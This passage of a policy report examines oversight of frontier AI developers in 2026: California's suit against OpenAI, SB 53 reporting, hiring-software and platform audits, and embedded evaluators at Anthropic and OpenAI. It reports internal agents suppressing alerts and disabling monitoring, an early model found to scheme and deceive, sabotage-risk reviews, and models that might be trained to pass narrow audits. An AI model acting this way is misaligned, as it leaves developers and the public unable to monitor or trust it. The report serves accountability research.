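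OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports since the hack, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

News reports say the suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance. Both apply to businesses in general and are much older than SB 53, the state's frontier AI safety law. The suit is California's largest legal action over frontier AI safety so far, but it does not appear to depend on SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on violations of other statutes.

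Published information has nevertheless helped the Attorney General. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive, an argument that depends on those promises being public. He also cited the company's October report that agents it used internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Because OpenAI's candour gave the state material for a lawsuit, other companies may be more reluctant to publish similar findings. A court could reduce that reluctance by imposing smaller penalties on companies that disclose promptly.

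### How many reports California has received

California has not published a count of the critical safety incidents that developers have reported. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has a web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, that explains the separate duty to send summaries of internal risk, but no total for those summaries appears to be public either.

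The state shares the confidential incident reports, sometimes redacted, with legislators and the governor (CalMatters, 2025). Even Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, seems to have had little information. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," she said at the August hearing. She also said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed.

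An absence of reports would be hard to interpret, because developers might have had no qualifying incidents, missed the ones they had, or judged them to be below the threshold. The Hugging Face hack shows that zero reports would not mean zero serious incidents, and OpenAI's list of 80 suggests that the gap between the two counts could be large.

This matters because SB 53 is supposed to give legislators evidence for later policy. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* concludes that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Lowering the threshold would help reveal incidents that developers know about and would prefer to keep quiet, but not those they have failed to notice.

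No fine under SB 53 is publicly known. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (November 2025) predicted that enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This has been largely right so far. A watchdog group raised the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, Hugging Face revealed that someone had attacked it, Reuters found the May incident, and the Attorney General had to demand the longer list.

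The state may become better at finding violations. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta's office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". These staff could compare a developer's framework with its records during an investigation, but SB 53 gives them no routine inspections through which they could learn that one is needed.

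## What happened when outsiders checked AI developers and platforms

No auditor will report under the Illinois law before 2028, but other audits of algorithms are already happening. New York City requires them for hiring software, and the European Union requires them for the largest online platforms. Frontier developers have also voluntarily let outsiders test their models, and since August 2026 Anthropic has had outside evaluators working in its offices.

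### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the results are public. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls it the world's first law to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

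The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each race and gender category. If a program recommends 40 per cent of male applicants and 30 per cent of female applicants for interview, the ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish the 0.75 and keep using the program.

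Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audits at 391 employers. Only 18 employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted the notice that tells applicants about the software. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software, so these numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. A company can conclude that its recruiters make the real decisions, and so post no audit. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such software, thinks it is exempt, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. That may be because the software was fair, but employers with bad results also had a reason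 to decide that the law didn't apply to them.

According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules largely leave auditors or standards bodies to decide how an auditor gets access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, whereas the department had found one, according to the compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the department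 handled complaints inconsistently and did little to look for violations itself. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

Developers will find the Illinois law harder to avoid because it covers them based on their computing power and revenue, not on how heavily they rely on a tool. Only a handful of companies qualify, so officials should notice if one publishes no audit. They could still miss a poor audit, as the New York department apparently did many times.

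### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes a broader audit duty on very large online platforms, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must undergo audits of their compliance with the act, including its rules on assessing and reducing the risks their services pose to society. The platforms choose and pay their auditors.

The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A platform that gets anything less than a positive opinion has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not following them and propose alternatives. It must then publish both the audit report and its response. Illinois does not require a developer to respond to its audit.

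Platforms published the first reports in late 2024, and several had negative overall opinions. A single failed duty makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform with one faulty form can get the same result as one with twenty serious failings. The act uses broad terms such as "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, so two competent auditors could disagree about similar conduct. A platform's response gives its own account of what it has fixed, which no auditor checks until the following year.

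The European Commission can act without waiting for an auditor. It opened its case against the social network X in December 2023, before any audit report had appeared, so the audits can't have prompted that case, though they may have helped in others. The Commission fined X €120 million two years later.

### Testing models before release

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. The company said in a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with the British and American governments' AI institutes and with the private evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. For its o3 model, the testers got early versions and the candidates for final release. These arrangements were voluntary, so a tester could warn the company but not stop a release.

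Some of the warnings did lead to changes. In 2025 the American institute found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker could have combined the flaws to take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The same year, Anthropic said that government testers had found a way past its safeguards, and that it had responded by redesigning the safeguards' structure instead of only blocking that method.

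In the example closest to a release decision, also from 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived people at high rates, and advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. Anthropic changed the model before releasing it. But Anthropic had noticed related problems itself, so it might have made the changes without Apollo's advice, and the evidence that the changes worked came mostly from Anthropic's own tests.

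All these fixes were in the companies' own interest, because a security flaw in a product threatens its customers and repairing it within a day costs little. The fixes show that outside testers can find things a developer has missed, but not that a developer would accept a finding that it disputed and that would be expensive to act on.

Testing shortly before release can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face hack, which arose much earlier in development. A model may do its worst damage while only the developer's staff are using it. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't see by sending questions to the model. Apollo Research sells evaluation services and would gain from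 wider access, but the hack supports its argument.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of frontier models, had reviewed Anthropic's documents before it moved into the company's offices. In a review published in March, METR (2026) assessed an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic sent METR a revised report during the review, and METR expected the public version to be updated to match. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that the public could not read, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Reviews like these can make a company's published account more accurate without changing its safeguards.

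METR also ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February and March 2026. For the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work on those terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information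 in certain predefined categories, and it decides whether something belongs in one of them.

The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

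METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. One of its main calculations gave an estimate of 1.9 times, which fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

The report also let readers compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document, where it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

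A court would struggle to call Anthropic's public statement false, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader would probably have imagined a smaller number, and only someone with access to the private version could have corrected that impression. Journal articles about antidepressants misled readers in a similar way.

METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a legitimate concern for a report on how to develop AI faster, and METR could still publish its main conclusions. But outsiders have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see, which makes METR's independence much more important.

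### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It presented them as fulfilling the company's commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's broader promise, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

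Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. METR can choose its own priorities within that run. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and manipulation. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its role looks more like contract work than an independent assessment.

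The published terms make three of the arrangements fairly easy to compare.

| Arrangement | Access | Redaction | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic can require it within preset categories, and decides what belongs in them | METR publishes its findings without a veto, and can say whether redactions affected them |
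| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers, for four months | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests, for six weeks | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results on internal-only models |

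Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the assessors' access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know which areas to treat with suspicion.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a larger weakness. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving OpenAI's staff, the public could not learn of it from Transluce's report. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could press the company to act. Confidential reports did change what companies did in the Gujarat trial, but those reports went to a regulator that could close factories.

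Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that managers cut a safety test short, Apollo Research might be able to establish this from the test records. If OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over its employees' evidence.

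Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticised the narrow access OpenAI gave outside organisations in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx said that only two of the organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo Research, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with bad news might reasonably say nothing.

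OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Transluce's pilot was due to start only in early December, so it is too soon to judge what assessors will find under these arrangements. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

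In October 2026 METR, which had deep access at OpenAI, reported gaps in the coverage of the company's internal monitoring. This led OpenAI to extend that coverage.

### How much an auditor can conclude

The word "audit" can describe a three-week test of one chatbot or permanent monitoring of a whole company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit justifies. The table gives their January 2026 view of each level.

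| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could conclude | What could escape notice | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months with one system, plus some internal documents | Standard tests found no sign of a particular dangerous ability | Hidden abilities, undisclosed models, and gaps between documents and practice | Possible now |
| 2, moderate | Months of access to systems, records, logs and staff | The company ran the tests it described and followed its own release rules | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
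| 3, high | Years of continuous access to all models and decisions | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Very difficult; perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks on hardware and computing records, by several independent teams | The company is complying even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Not feasible; perhaps late 2027 |

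In the earlier example, a developer promised to test all ten of its models for biological misuse but tested nine. A level 1 auditor examines a single model, and would miss the gap unless that model was the untested one. A level 2 auditor who checked the records of three randomly chosen models would have a 30 per cent chance of finding it. Checking all ten would reveal it.

Suppose the developer has also secretly trained an eleventh model. A level 2 auditor would probably never find out, because audits at that level assume the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. At level 3, the auditor compares the company's total computing use with the training runs it has declared, so a large secret run should show up as unexplained computing use. Level 4 is meant for a company that would also falsify its computing records. Brundage and colleagues think governments may eventually need level 4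 to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

Even an accurate audit can mislead if readers apply it too widely. A developer may have strong safeguards on its public chatbot and weak ones on an internal version with more permissions. If an auditor examines only the chatbot, readers may wrongly conclude that the internal version is just as safe. Two components that are safe separately can also be dangerous together, as when a developer connects a safe model to software that lets it take many actions in a row. For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, including its hardware and how it makes decisions.

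They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers. METR's work at Anthropic had roughly the duration and access of level 2, but METR answered only one question, about the pace of research. It didn't establish whether Anthropic had followed all its safety commitments, so the work wasn't a general level 2 audit of the company.

The estimated costs are modest for companies of this size. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 several million dollars a year. They stress that these estimates are very uncertain.

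### Are there enough auditors?

METR needed about 27 person-weeks of work to answer one broad question about one company. If six developers each needed a full assessment twice a year, and each assessment covered ten such questions, a rough calculation suggests the work would occupy about 70 people full time. Those people would need rare skills, and AI companies are competing to hire them.

Few outside organisations assess frontier AI developers. METR is assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, and both METR and Apollo Research tested OpenAI's models in earlier years. If one of these organisations overlooked a type of problem, it could miss that problem at every company it assessed. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff to be a serious check on even one company.

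One response is to combine organisations, with a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the conclusions and hires specialists in biology or computer security for parts of the work. Anthropic already uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators alongside METR. Brundage and colleagues also suggest giving academic researchers extra training and part-time audit work, since many have the necessary technical skills.

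Legal risk could discourage new auditors. A developer might sue over a report that damaged its share price, and even an unsuccessful suit could ruin a small non-profit auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. But too broad an exemption could leave nobody liable when both the developer and the auditor had been careless.

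Having more auditors would not necessarily make audits comparable. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Results also depend on the software around a model, so a weaker model with better software can outperform a stronger one.

### Can outsiders keep the secrets?

An auditor with deep access is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that it had two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

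Anthropic and OpenAI both address this risk by having evaluators work on company premises with company devices, so the most sensitive material does not have to reach the evaluators' own systems. An auditor who works for several developers might still carry a commercial secret from one to another, even unintentionally. Companies planning a merger handle a similar problem with "clean teams", small groups who can read confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would give an advantage.

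When auditors work on a developer's equipment, the developer can also see their test questions more easily. Brundage and colleagues want secure systems that protect the developer's model from the auditor and the auditor's tests from the developer. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

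METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November report, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free. Transluce is also taking no fee from OpenAI, though OpenAI will pay for computing power and equipment. These arrangements avoid the most obvious problem with having companies pay their own auditors. But the evaluators have to raise money elsewhere, and donations may not support the dozens of experts needed to audit every developer regularly.

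An unpaid evaluator can still depend on the company it evaluates. Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would disqualify many of METR's staff.

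Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside large banks. The comparison fails on the most important point, because a bank can't send its examiners away. In its defence, METR says that it publishes its conflicts of interest and the limits on its work, and that its November report embarrassed Anthropic a little. But one report isn't enough to tell what would happen after a much more damaging finding.

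OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence. Still, a company that might one day sell itself to the developer it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

Governments could reduce these pressures by paying evaluators or guaranteeing their access. Anthropic set itself a 15 December deadline to propose how governments might support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. A developer has a stake in such rules, so legislators would be wise to get proposals from others too.

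Someone also needs to check the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, then publishing how often auditors agree. That would be expensive, and few developers would welcome two teams. But without it, readers can't easily distinguish a careful evaluator from a lenient one, especially when the developer has redacted most of the evidence.

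### Findings that go out of date

A frontier developer can change its systems many times between yearly audits. It might connect a model to a web browser, loosen a filter that blocks too many harmless questions, or send some requests to a cheaper model. Any of these changes could make an earlier finding wrong, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

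One proposal is to check different things on different schedules. An auditor could review a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, examine each major release or serious incident as it happened, and use software to watch for daily changes. Each finding would state the conditions it depended on, such as the model version and filter settings, and would lapse automatically if they changed.

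Suppose an auditor confirms in March that a model refuses requests for help with pathogens, and the developer gives the model a new search tool in April. The finding would no longer be valid until someone repeated the tests. But if every small update invalidated a finding, companies would constantly wait for auditors, and readers would learn to ignore warnings that findings were out of date. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new check.

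Yearly audits are more useful for questions about the past. If an auditor establishes that a developer skipped a promised test in June, that finding remains true after any later update. Compliance audit findings therefore stay valid longer than safety assessments, though they are less informative about the danger.

### The risk of box-ticking

New York's audits of hiring software show how narrow an audit can be. The auditor calculates the impact ratios and the employer posts them, but neither has to check whether the software picks good candidates or treats disabled applicants fairly. An AI developer could similarly pass a narrow audit by training a model to do well on the few tests that every auditor uses.

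Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors choose their own tests and follow up unexpected problems. This makes audits harder to prepare for, but it also makes their results less consistent and gives developers more reason to look for auditors with lenient methods. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors register their questions and pass marks before they see any results, as medical researchers do, while staying free to report anything else they find. Registration would prevent an auditor from quietly lowering a pass mark later.
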